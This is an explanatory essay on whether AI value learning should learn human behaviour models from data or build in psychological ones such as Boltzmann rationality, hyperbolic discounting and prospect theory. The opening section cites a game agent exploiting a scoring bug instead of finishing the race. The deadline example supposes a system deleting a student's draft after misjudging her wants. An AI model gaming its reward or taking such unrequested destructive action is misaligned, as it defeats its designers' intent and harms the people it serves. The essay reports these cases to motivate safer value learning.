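# Can learned models of human behaviour replace hand-built psychological models in AI value learning?

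## Inferring what people want from what they do

Value learning tries to have an AI system infer what people want instead of giving it a hand-written objective, because hand-written objectives can go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention an agent trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. It never finished the course, and instead exploited a bug that let it get a high score by crashing round in circles. Rohin Shah argues more generally in his 2018 essay *What is ambitious value learning?* that even small errors in a specification can lead to bad results, and suggests that machine learning could perhaps find in data what nobody manages to write by hand.

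The data are mostly records of what people do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each state or action, and the system learns behaviour that earns high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Rudolf Kálmán had proposed the idea in 1964 as inverse optimal control. Much of the later argument is about the assumption of optimality, because people do not behave optimally.

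### Why not simply copy the person

Behaviour cloning is simpler than inferring a reward function. It trains a network to do whatever the person did in the same situation, and it needs no theory of what the person wanted. Researchers who infer a reward function instead usually want the system either to do better than the person or to cope with situations in which nobody has watched the person act.

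A copy inherits the mistakes of the original, so at best it matches human performance. A system that knows the goal can in principle do better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, showed this on eight Atari games. For each game they took twelve recordings of a half-trained game-playing agent and ranked them from worst to best. They trained a network to give higher total reward to the higher-ranked recordings, and then trained a fresh agent to maximise that learned reward. The new agent beat the best recording in seven of the eight games. In Breakout it averaged 221.3 points, where the best recording had 32 and a cloning method managed 13. (In Hero it scored nothing at all.)

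This result depended heavily on the ranking. Brown and colleagues point out that ordinary IRL looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrator seem nearly optimal, so its results stay close to the demonstrator's level. A system that infers a reward can outperform people only if it can also tell which parts of their behaviour were failures.

Route planning is the clearest example of how a learned reward can apply to new situations. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that infers from recorded trips how travellers trade off travel time, distance, road type and other factors, over a road network of 200 million states. Once the system has a reward for each stretch of road, it can use the same rewards for every destination, because only the goal changes. A directly learned policy would need separate instructions for each destination.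 For driving worldwide, routes planned with the learned reward matched the traveller's route exactly about 50% of the time, compared with 43% for a hand-designed cost function.

Inferred rewards do not always transfer to new environments, though. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, collected 100 demonstrations from simulated experts in small artificial environments, then measured the worst shortfall from the best possible result across 1,000 environments the learner had never seen. A reward inferred from one training environment gave a shortfall of 18.2, worse than the 15.1 from plain cloning. A reward inferred from several different environments reduced it to 2.9. Some of that gain comes from variety alone, since an imitation method that also learned from varied environments reached 4.9. On a more unevenly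 varied training set, the gap between those two methods was much wider, at 13.6 for the inferred reward and 24.5 for imitation. The simulated experts also followed exactly the choice rule that the IRL method assumed, which real people do not.

### Planners and human models

That choice rule is the part of IRL that matters most for what follows. A state is the situation at one moment, and an action is something the person can do in it. A policy gives the person's action in each state, or the probability of each action. The reward function represents what the person wants. The choice rule takes the reward function and the situation and produces a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call this rule the planner, as do Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. In symbols, policy = planner(situation, reward function).

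The planner need not be a good one, since it includes the person's forgetfulness, overconfidence and every other bias as well as their foresight and skill. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with simulated agents crossing a grid where some squares carry rewards and others penalties. An agent may slip sideways on any step. An overconfident agent underestimates this risk and takes the shortest path, beside a large patch of penalties. An underconfident agent wants the same things but makes a long detour. An observer who assumed that both planned perfectly would conclude that the overconfident agent hardly minds the penalties and that the underconfident one cares a great deal about avoiding them.

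Nobody can observe a planner directly, so an AI system that watches people has to assume or learn something about it. That assumption is the human model. Run forwards, a human model predicts behaviour: given what this person wants, here is what they will probably do. IRL runs it backwards. The system considers many candidate reward functions, asks of each how probable it would have made the behaviour that actually occurred, and shifts its belief towards the candidates that do well. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the step as Bayes' rule:

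P(reward | choice) ∝ P(choice | reward) × P(reward)

The last term is what the system believed beforehand. The middle term is the human model, and the system can learn from the choice only through it. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) concludes that if a model cannot explain people's behaviour even when their reward is known, inverting it will not recover the correct reward from behaviour alone.

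### The standard model: Boltzmann rationality

The usual human model supposes that people choose better options more often, though not always. The probability of choosing an option a grows with the exponential of its value v(a):

P(a) ∝ exp(β · v(a))

Dividing by the sum of the same expression over all the options makes the probabilities add up to one. In a task with many steps, v(a) covers the reward to be expected later on as well as the immediate one. With only two options, a and b, the formula comes down to the gap between them:

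P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (v(a) − v(b))))

β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, the person picks each option half the time, whatever the options are worth. If a is worth one unit more than b, a person with β = 1 chooses a 73% of the time, and a person with β = 5 chooses it more than 99% of the time. As β goes to infinity, the probability of choosing the better option approaches 1. The person's choices reveal only the product of β and the value gap, so a system that does not know β cannot distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences.

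Boltzmann rationality has lasted for good reasons. It captures an important regularity, highlighted in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. With β = 1, a gap of 3 gives the better option 95% of the choices and a gap of 0.1 gives it 52%. The model also assumes very little. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the most random pattern of choice for a person whose choices are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best; a wider margin means a lower β. Shah argued in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan that a usable model has to give every action a decent probability and rank better actions above worse ones, and that Boltzmann rationality is a reasonable choice if those are the only demands. It was still the standard model in 2026, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper about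 training language models on people's comparisons between answers.

### Noise and systematic bias

In this model, people's mistakes fall at random around the best choice. With enough observations they average out, so the option a person picks most often is the one they value most. But psychologists have documented many systematic biases, which are departures from the best choice that recur in one direction. More observations of such a bias only make it look more deliberate.

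Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and misses the deadline anyway. This is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. An AI system that models this fallacy can infer that the student wanted to finish on time. A system that treats all mistakes as random noise cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can also cause harm. If the system attributes the behaviour to a bias towards short-term rewards, it may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

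A Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random. When a person makes the same mistake every time, the model can explain it either as a random error that happened on every occasion, which is extremely unlikely, or as the outcome the person wanted. Shah and Filan agreed in their conversation that the model will favour the second explanation.

Adjusting β does not remove the problem. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports tests on simulated people with biases, in which fitting β to the person helped but could not always capture how a systematic bias affected their choices. Under the formula, a lower β means that the same choices imply stronger preferences, but for any β above zero, the option chosen more often is inferred to be the preferred one. The inference is therefore wrong when a bias makes someone usually choose what they want less.

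### Cake or salad

Suppose someone eats lunch in the same canteen every day and picks cake over salad 80% of the time. What do they want?

Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, the odds of choosing cake over salad equal exp(v(cake) − v(salad)). Here the odds are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, so cake is worth ln 4 ≈ 1.39 more than salad. After ten lunches, eight of them cake, the data are about 7 times as likely under a gap of 1.39 as under no gap. After a hundred lunches in the same proportion, they are more than 200 million times as likely.

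The same choices can imply the opposite preference under a different human model. If immediate pleasure pulls people towards cake with a strength of 2, on top of what they value, the odds of cake become exp(v(cake) − v(salad) + 2). Adding a term like this is an ordinary way to model a bias. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does the same for the habit of repeating one's last action, with the size of the term fitted to data. The diner's choices have not changed, so the value gap and the pull must still add up to 1.39. The value gap is therefore 1.39 − 2 = −0.61, which means that the diner values salad more than cake by 0.61. An AI system using the first model orders cake for the diner, while one using the second orders salad because it attributes the diner's preference for cake to the pull of immediate pleasure.

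Both models predict exactly the same rate of choosing cake, 80%. Observing more lunches in the same canteen would never distinguish them, because the choices determine only the sum of value and pull, not how much each contributes.

Watching the diner order a week ahead might help. If the pull works only on food within reach, the second model then predicts cake 35% of the time, while the first still predicts 80%. A switch to salad would count against the first model, but it would not quite settle what the diner wants. People may simply want different things at noon from what they want a week earlier, in which case neither choice is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a far more general version of this difficulty, showing that any reward function fits the behaviour if we assume nothing about the planner.

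### Three views of where the human model should come from

What a system infers that people want depends on its model of human behaviour, and there are three views on how much of that model can be learned from data and how much must be assumed. One is that a neural network should learn the model from large amounts of behavioural data, because people go wrong in more ways than any researcher could list. Another is that researchers should write it down from psychological theory, fitting at most a few parameters to data, because a system needs some account of what a mistake is before it can correct for one. A third is to build in a little structure, such as the assumption that people are roughly competent at getting what they want, and learn the rest from data. Shah and colleagues favoured such a "middle ground" after trying to learn the planners of simulated people.

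## The case for learning the human model from data

The argument for learning the human model starts from the many ways people go wrong. Researchers have written IRL algorithms for particular biases, and Shah and colleagues list some that account for short-sightedness, overweighting the present, attitudes to risk, or mistaken beliefs about what one's own actions will do. Each algorithm suits a person who has that bias. But an AI system watching a stranger would have to work out which bias the person is displaying, and Shah and colleagues think it "hopeless" to do this exactly.

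Biases also interact. People typically prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the 30 days are up they sometimes take the $100. Researchers model this as hyperbolic discounting, a steep preference for whatever is available now. How such people act also depends on whether they foresee that they will be tempted. Shah and colleagues simulated both kinds of person on a grid with a small reward on the way to a large one. The naive agent set off for the large reward but stopped at the small one when it got close, while the sophisticated agent foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route around it. A hand-built model therefore has to specify the discounting, whether the person foresees its effects, and how the two combine. Twenty biases that a person may or may not have give about a million possible combinations, and each bias can also vary in strength.

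Many biases also depend on context. People judge an event more likely if they can easily recall an example, so their errors vary with what they remember. Shah and colleagues saw no obvious way to reproduce this on their grid and used simplified overconfident and underconfident agents instead.

A wrong assumption about bias can do more harm than no assumption. In the case of the student who missed the deadline, a Boltzmann model doesn't assume that the error goes in a particular direction. A model that assumes the student is biased towards the present includes more psychology, but its result is further from the truth.

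Shah has also argued for hand-built models. In a note introducing *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, an essay by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, he accepts that a hard-coded model of bias would probably be incomplete and inaccurate. He still expects it to do better than assuming that humans are optimal, and says researchers could improve it as they noticed its failures. Those failures are hard to notice, though, because nobody can look up what the person really wanted.

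Economists are used to working with models they know to be wrong. In *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025) treat misspecification as the normal case. They point out that when a model is wrong and the data overdetermine it, two ways of fitting it estimate different quantities, rather than giving better and worse estimates of the same one. The way researchers choose to fit a misspecified human model may therefore partly determine what it implies about someone's wants.

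### What a list of biases leaves out

A hand-built model can be wrong about more than a person's biases. In a 2017 essay, *Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning*, Steinhardt and Evans add the person's available options, the information they act on and the plans they are part-way through. If a system wrongly treats an action as possible for someone, it may infer that they strongly wanted to avoid it. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a system that assumes they knew this infers that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting a password, a system may infer that they want to reset it.

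Steinhardt and Evans's worked example is close to the student's. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. An optimal agent would do it on the first day or never, because finishing early is slightly better. Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to Alice's behaviour. The first treated her as optimal apart from random noise, and after six days of waiting it gave a very high probability that the task was worth less to her than the effort. When she finished on the ninth day, this model attributed all her behaviour to heavy noise, and its estimate of the task's value to her returned roughly to where it started. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never gave a high probability that Alice did not care about the task.

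The discounting model did better because its designers had thought of the right bias. If Alice had waited because she expected the task to take an hour, the same model might have wrongly inferred that she was biased toward the present. Supporters of learned models hope that a network trained on data from enough procrastinators would not need anyone to guess why they delay.

### Good predictions from the wrong values

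The same essay also contains an argument against learned models. Machine learning is good at matching observed data, but values and beliefs are hidden variables. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the person's plan could predict all 100, but minor errors could bring it below 99, and training on predictions alone would then select the model with the wrong values. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, the selected model would wrongly predict that the person keeps doing the boring work.

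Steinhardt and Evans doubt that getting a person's goal right would improve finer predictions, such as how the person goes about the work. Their doubt comes from language modelling. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, yet models built on that structure predicted the next word worse than models that treated a sentence as a simple sequence.

More data may not help if it is the wrong kind. Internet companies mostly hold short records of many people, but a long plan shows up only in a long record of one person. Similarly, if two successive polls of different people show a candidate's support rising by 2 points, they can't show whether 2% of voters switched to her or 6% switched to her and 4% switched away. Even long records have gaps. A browsing log may contain months of course notes but not the exam they were for.

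Some cases would remain unclear even with unlimited data. Bob, a long-term smoker, would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations, including hypothetical ones, but Steinhardt and Evans argue that the theory may still be false. People who reject it draw on their experience of addiction, and they may predict Bob's behaviour no better than people who accept it.

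### Learning across many tasks

Supporters of learned models can reply that if people plan in much the same way across many tasks, one learned planner has to account for their behaviour in all of them, and an explanation that fits only one task will fail on the others. Shah and colleagues built their learned planners on this assumption.

In the canteen example, the logarithm of the odds of choosing cake equals the value gap plus the pull of immediate pleasure. Suppose the system observes 100 different choices and assumes the same pull in each. It then has 100 totals but 101 unknowns, one value gap for each choice and the shared pull. If it is also given the value gap for one choice, it can subtract that from the total to find the pull, and then work out the other 99 value gaps. Without the assumption of a shared pull, knowing one value gap would reveal nothing about the others.

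Filan suggested creating the known case with a method from experimental economics, paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who weighs a prize by its probability, however that person feels about money. But this assumes that people handle probabilities correctly, and misjudging probabilities is one of the biases the system is supposed to learn.

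Shah admitted to Filan that he could not formally define what it means for a planner to be "the same" across tasks. A long list of instructions, one for each situation, technically counts as a single planner. To exclude such a list, the system must be biased towards simple planners, and Shah relied on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions.

There is a tension here that I think matters more than the missing definition.

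Hand-written lists of biases fail because biases change with context, but learning biases across tasks works only if they don't change much. Shah and colleagues call their assumption strong for this reason. People may well plan alike in variations of one task, but they probably use different rules of thumb in different domains. A network can learn a separate planner for each domain, but each one brings back unknowns that sharing a planner had removed.

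### The bitter lesson

The history of AI gives another reason to learn the human model from data. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge into AI systems, which helped for a while, until general methods that use more computation did better. In 1997, a program that relied on deep search beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had been encoding human understanding of the game. Search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models overtook systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers dropped their hand-designed features for deep learning.

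Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and wants researchers to build in only the methods that can find good approximations to them. His advice applies directly to human models, since a written list of biases is the kind of thing he advises against building in.

In all of Sutton's examples, though, somebody could check the output, such as whether a program won a game or a transcript matched the recording. Extra computation helped because there was a score to improve. The lesson plausibly carries over to predicting people's choices, since those predictions can also be scored. Centaur, a language model that researchers fine-tuned on choices from psychology experiments, is an attempt to apply it there. But inferences about what people want have no such score. A larger network might predict Bob's smoking more accurately without making it any clearer whether he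 values smoking.

Supporters of learning could try to supply the missing score. Steinhardt and Evans mention the idea that people's choices are a reliable sign of their values when they have had time to reflect, consult experts or try out the options. If that is right, a system would only need to learn to predict those choices. Steinhardt and Evans consider it hard to turn this into a practical and safe algorithm. Somebody would also have to decide how much reflection is enough, which is a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about which behaviour counts as a mistake.

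Sutton's own examples also keep some built-in structure. He notes that modern vision networks still use certain invariances and convolution, which applies the same pattern detector across the whole image. A planner shared across tasks would be a similarly modest piece of structure.

### A network that learned to predict other agents

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built the ToMnet, an early learned model of other agents. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to represent what others believe, want and intend. Earlier researchers had written down a model of agents as noisy planners and then inverted it. The ToMnet had to learn from examples both how agents behave and how to draw inferences about a new one. The agents were computer programs that moved around small grid mazes containing coloured objects.

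The ToMnet consists of three neural networks:

- The character net reads records of what an agent did in earlier mazes. It turns each record into a list of numbers and adds the lists up to describe the agent.
- The mental state net reads what the agent has done so far in the current maze and produces another list of numbers.
- The prediction net takes both lists and the current state of the maze. It predicts the agent's next move, which object the agent will end up with and where it will spend its time.

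Training compares the predictions with what the agent did and adjusts all three networks together. The ToMnet never receives the agents' rewards. Because it trains on many different agents, it learns what agents generally do and how to adjust its predictions after seeing a little of a new agent's behaviour.

In one experiment, each agent had its own preferences among four objects and planned perfectly. When the researchers limited the ToMnet's description of each agent to two numbers, the descriptions of agents with the same favourite object clustered together. In a variant, a fifth of the agents received a large penalty for every step. If the observed agent had gone a long way for an object, the ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek the same object from any starting point. If the agent had taken the nearest object, the ToMnet mostly predicted that the agent would take a nearby object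 again.

The result that best supports learning came from agents that were themselves neural networks. Some of them saw only nearby squares and had no memory, and the ToMnet sorted these into two groups that the researchers had not known about. One group followed walls by the left-hand rule and the other by the right-hand rule. The researchers could hardly have written that habit into a model beforehand. (They found the groups only after forcing the ToMnet to compress its descriptions of agents. Before that, they could make out little structure in them.)

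The ToMnet also handled missing information, as in the closed café example. The researchers sometimes swapped the objects without the agent seeing. Although the ToMnet had a view of the whole maze, it predicted that the agent would return to where its favourite object had been. Nobody had programmed in what the agents could see. When trained without any swaps, the ToMnet made much the same predictions, although it somewhat overestimated how much distant changes would affect agents.

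The ToMnet is limited as a tool for value learning. It takes past behaviour as input but not a reward function, so IRL cannot invert it to infer one. Preferences were easy to identify in the first experiment, but those agents planned perfectly and so always pursued what they wanted. To make the ToMnet state agents' beliefs explicitly, Rabinowitz and colleagues had to train the agents to report where they thought objects were, then train the ToMnet on those reports. They doubted that this would scale, because it requires access to others' hidden beliefs. Labels for what people actually want would be at least as hard to obtain. None of the experiments used human behaviour.

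Researchers have since extended the design. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes several successors, including ToMnet+, which predicts where an agent wants to go with over 80% accuracy. The review also lists the ToMnet's need for large amounts of training data as a limitation. *ToMCAT* (2025) reuses the three networks to model teammates. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), a network infers a partner's intentions in the cooking game Overcooked. But it chooses from a list the researchers wrote in advance, and the game supplies the correct labels.

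Other recent work combines language models with explicit planning. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) raises the concern that deep-learning systems may solve theory-of-mind tasks through shortcuts. It combines a language model with inverse planning, which infers goals and beliefs by running an explicit model of planning backwards. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) includes several more such hybrids in its survey.

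## The case for building in psychological models

Inverse planning can infer what a person values from their behaviour even when the person plans badly. Researchers can write a bias into the model of planning, and the inference then allows for it. Unlike a network trained only to predict behaviour, such a model has separate parts for what the person values and how the person goes wrong, so an AI system acting on the person's behalf can use the first and leave out the second.

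*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model in which people make two kinds of mistake: giving in to temptation and acting on false beliefs. The model can infer preferences from a single observed walk to a restaurant.

### Hyperbolic discounting

The model of temptation is hyperbolic discounting. A person who has to wait d days for a reward multiplies its value by

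1 / (1 + k · d)

where k measures how steeply the person discounts the future. With k = 1, $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31 ≈ 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32 ≈ 3.44, so the person prefers the $110. Once the 30 days are up, the $100 counts in full and the $110 is worth only 110/2 = 55. The switch comes nine days before the $100 is due, when both offers are worth exactly 10. Someone who discounted by a fixed percentage a day would never switch, because one extra day of waiting would always cost the same proportion of the value.

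The formula has one parameter, k, so fitting it takes very little data. A person with k = 0.2 would switch five days before the $100 is due instead of nine. If only money matters to the person and their choices contain no noise, the day of the switch is enough to work out k. A network with no built-in model of discounting would have to learn the whole curve from examples.

Evans and colleagues treat the value before discounting as what the person really prefers, and so assume that taking the $100 is a mistake. The formula alone does not establish that.

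### Planning with and without self-knowledge

Evans and colleagues simulated agents walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or one of two doughnut shops. Each place gives the agent some utility on arrival and some after one more step.

Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −6 afterwards, while the café is worth 2 on arrival and 8 afterwards. The café is better overall, with a total of 10 against the doughnut's 4. With k = 1, an agent three steps from the doughnut shop and five from the café values the doughnut at 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.3 and the café at 2/6 + 8/7 ≈ 1.48, so it sets off for the café. Two steps later, it values the doughnut at 10/2 − 6/3 = 3 and the café at only 2/4 + 8/5 = 2.1.

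A naive agent takes the route past the shop and gives in, while a sophisticated agent takes a longer route that avoids it, like the agents that Shah and colleagues simulated. Both agents value a move by predicting their own later choices, and their equations differ only in the delay used for those predictions. The naive agent keeps counting the delay from the present, so it expects to rank the options later as it ranks them today. The sophisticated agent resets the delay to zero at each future choice, as it will when it actually makes that choice.

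The agents can also be wrong about the world. Each assigns a probability to every way things might be, such as the noodle shop being open, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule when it sees something new. The agents choose by the Boltzmann rule, with a noise parameter that serves as β. The model reduces to the standard one when k is zero and the agent has full knowledge, so the data can still support the standard explanation.

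### Inferring the bias and the preference together

An AI system watching one of these agents doesn't know its utilities, its beliefs, its discount rate, its noise level, or whether it is naive, sophisticated or free of the bias. Evans and colleagues infer all of these at once:

P(agent | actions) ∝ P(actions | agent) × P(agent)

Their program calculates how probable the observed walk would be for each agent in a grid of possible agents. When an agent heads towards the café but stops for a doughnut, two explanations fit well: its choices are very noisy, or it is naive. If it is naive, it must value the café more than the doughnut, because it set off towards the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnut on the way. When an agent takes the long way to the café and the noodle shop is closed, another possibility is that it wanted noodles and didn't know about the closure.

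In the result that matters most for value learning, the agent chose lunch three times, eating doughnuts twice and going to the café once, by the long route. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and attributes the café visit to noise. The model with biases assigns a 59% probability to the agent preferring the café, and a higher one if the prior probability of high noise is lower.

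Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. Of 50 people who saw the three lunches, 54% thought the agent preferred the café. This is close to the model's 59%, but it is weak evidence because the margin of error on their answers, 7 points, includes an even split. Two other experiments support the model better. In one, 120 people knew that the agent was well informed and had seen it go to the café before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the other, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. The three most common kinds matched the model's top three, and false beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation for both the people and the model.

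This is evidence that the model captures common sense about temptation, but common sense can be wrong about what somebody wants. Evans and colleagues call for a standard other than human judgement and for tests in more realistic settings. Checking every possible agent was feasible on a small grid, but each additional bias multiplies the number to check.

### Prospect theory

For choices involving risk, the best-known psychological model is prospect theory. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised their earlier version and fitted it to the choices of 25 graduate students. In this theory people judge an outcome x as a gain or a loss from a reference point, often their current position:

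v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent of 0.88 means that each further dollar matters slightly less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 is loss aversion, and it makes a loss count more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. People also replace each probability p with a weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

A gamble that pays a single prize x with probability p is worth w(p) · v(x), where w(p) is the weight given to the probability and v(x) is the value of the prize. For gains, γ was 0.61, so a 10% chance gets a weight of about 19% and a 90% chance gets about 71%. For losses, γ was 0.69.

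Tversky and Kahneman found the sure amount that each student considered as good, or as bad, as a gamble. The medians show the pattern that the two functions produce together:

| Gamble | Average outcome | Median equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $50 | $5 | $9 |
| 90% chance of winning $50 | $45 | $37 |
| 10% chance of losing $50 | −$5 | −$8 |
| 90% chance of losing $50 | −$45 | −$39 |

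The students took risks for unlikely gains and to avoid likely losses, but were cautious when gains were likely or losses unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the full pattern.

A model fitted to 25 students would be a weak foundation without later work. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) reports a test of the original 1979 methods on 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original results held for 94% of the items, though some effects were smaller. Other famous findings have replicated less well. The replications in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* confirmed that people are more averse to risk with gains than with losses (84% against 56%), but found no reliable evidence that people are more willing to go out of their way to save $5 on a $15 purchase than on a $125 one. A researcher who builds in biases by hand can at least choose those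 that have replicated.

The parameters of a psychological model also have meanings that people can inspect. If a system estimates that someone's loss aversion is 40, a researcher can see at once that something has gone wrong, but they can't check a single weight in a neural network this way. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives this as one reason for building a value function shaped like prospect theory's into IRL. Some methods for training language models now borrow from prospect theory too.

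### Deciding whether loss aversion is a mistake

Most people would turn down a coin flip that would win them $150 or lose them $100. The students Tversky and Kahneman studied typically wanted a possible gain of about $200 before they would risk losing $100. Suppose an AI system manages the savings of someone who turns down the $150 bet. The system has to decide whether to accept such bets for them.

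Prospect theory predicts that the person will refuse the bet, but it doesn't settle whether their loss aversion is a preference or a bias, because the refusal is equally likely either way. If losing $100 would really hurt them more than twice as much as winning $100 would please them, the factor of 2.25 belongs in the reward function, and the system should turn down the bet. If the hurt would soon pass and they would later regret years of rejected good bets, the factor belongs in the planner as a bias, and the system should accept.

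Every part of prospect theory requires the same decision about whether it describes an error or something the person values. Probability weighting is the easiest to call an error, because a 10% chance is still 10% however large it feels, but someone who overpays for insurance may be buying relief from worry. The value curve is harder to call an error, since a person with little money may have good reason to care more about the first $100 than the next.

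Framing effects give clearer evidence of a mistake. People often choose differently when the same options are described as gains instead of losses, and *Choice Bracketing revisited* reports unusually large effects of presentation on risky choices. If someone cares only about the outcomes, two opposite answers to the same problem can't both be right, but the contradiction doesn't show which one is.

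Decision analysts met this problem well before AI researchers did. They estimate how much people value outcomes by asking them about gambles, then use the estimates to recommend decisions. If people maximised expected utility, two standard methods of estimation would give identical results, but the results differ. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) treats loss aversion and probability weighting as biases and corrects the estimates for them.

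The students' answers illustrate such a correction. Their median answer was that a 50% chance of $100 was worth the same as $36 for certain. If they weighed probabilities accurately, this would mean that $36 is worth half as much to them as $100. But the fitted formula gives a 50% chance a weight of only about 42%, so after correction $36 is worth about 42% as much to them as $100. The correction therefore attributes part of their caution to misjudging probability rather than to how they value money.

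In an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, corrections based on prospect theory removed the discrepancy between the two methods. This is an advantage, although two methods can agree and both be wrong. Bleichrodt and colleagues also recommended the corrections for cases where an analyst cannot work through the biases with the person. An AI system that can ask questions may often be able to do that, which would be better than applying the corrections.

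### Biases that come from the cost of thinking

Prospect theory describes how people choose without explaining why. Resource rationality tries to derive people's biases from a general principle. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose modelling the mind as making the best use of limited time and computing power. The idea comes from AI, where a program is "bounded-optimal" for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Applied to a person, the quantity to maximise is

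expected value of the choice − cost of the thinking

Suppose someone choosing a phone contract at random would lose $12 on average compared with the best contract. Each minute spent comparing contracts halves the expected loss but takes time and effort worth $2. The total cost is $12 with no thinking, $8 after one minute, $7 after two and $7.50 after three. The best plan is to stop after two minutes and accept an expected loss of $3. In the simulations in *Pause before action*, the net benefit also rises to a peak and then falls as thinking continues.

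This suggests a useful way to define a mistake in value learning. Stopping after two minutes was not irrational, but the person would still prefer the better contract if someone else did the comparing. An AI system that can compare contracts with little effort could recover that $3. If it ignored the effort of comparing for the person, it might infer that they liked something about the worse contract.

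Limited thinking can also produce systematic bias. Someone who can imagine only a few possible outcomes of a decision may do well to focus on the extreme ones. This makes their estimates vary less but pushes them in one direction. The theory therefore explains a known bias, people's tendency to give extreme events too much weight, as a sensible use of a small sample.

Resource rationality is also connected to Boltzmann rationality. *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes models in which people trade the value of an option against the effort of departing from a default policy, and the result is a policy with some randomness in it. In a common version,

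P(a) ∝ P₀(a) · exp(β · v(a))

where P₀(a) is the probability of choosing a out of habit, without any thought. If habit favours no option, this is the Boltzmann formula again.

The canteen example fits this version. If habit alone would make the diner choose cake 88% of the time, it pulls towards cake with a strength of ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2, the number a researcher previously had to put in by hand. With β = 1, a diner with this habit who chooses cake at 80% of lunches values salad more. Under this theory, people in a hurry have less time to think, which means a lower β, so their choices should move towards habit. Comparing rushed and unhurried lunches could therefore measure the pull of habit separately from value, which more lunches of the same kind could not do. This depends on the theory being right about hurried people, some of whom may simply grab what they like best.

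### Models that run forwards and backwards

Ho and Griffiths (2021) write in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that engineers often ask them for the latest model of human behaviour in a form they can plug into a system, and they have to reply that no such model exists. Engineers need a model that is accurate and also applies to new situations, but in Ho and Griffiths's account, theories have tended to gain accuracy at the expense of generality, or the reverse. Expected utility theory applies to any situation but predicts people's behaviour inaccurately. A catalogue of heuristics and biases may describe people well in particular situations, but it is hard to know which heuristic will dominate in a new one.

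They see resource rationality as a way to have both. To apply it, a researcher treats each step of thinking as an action that takes time or effort, then computes the best sequence of steps using mathematics that engineers also use for robots. In one study, people chose between three snacks while a camera tracked their eyes. The model treated each moment of looking at a snack as a noisy reading of its value, after which the person decides whether to look again and where. It explained why people look longer at the snacks they like more, which are the ones most relevant to the final choice.

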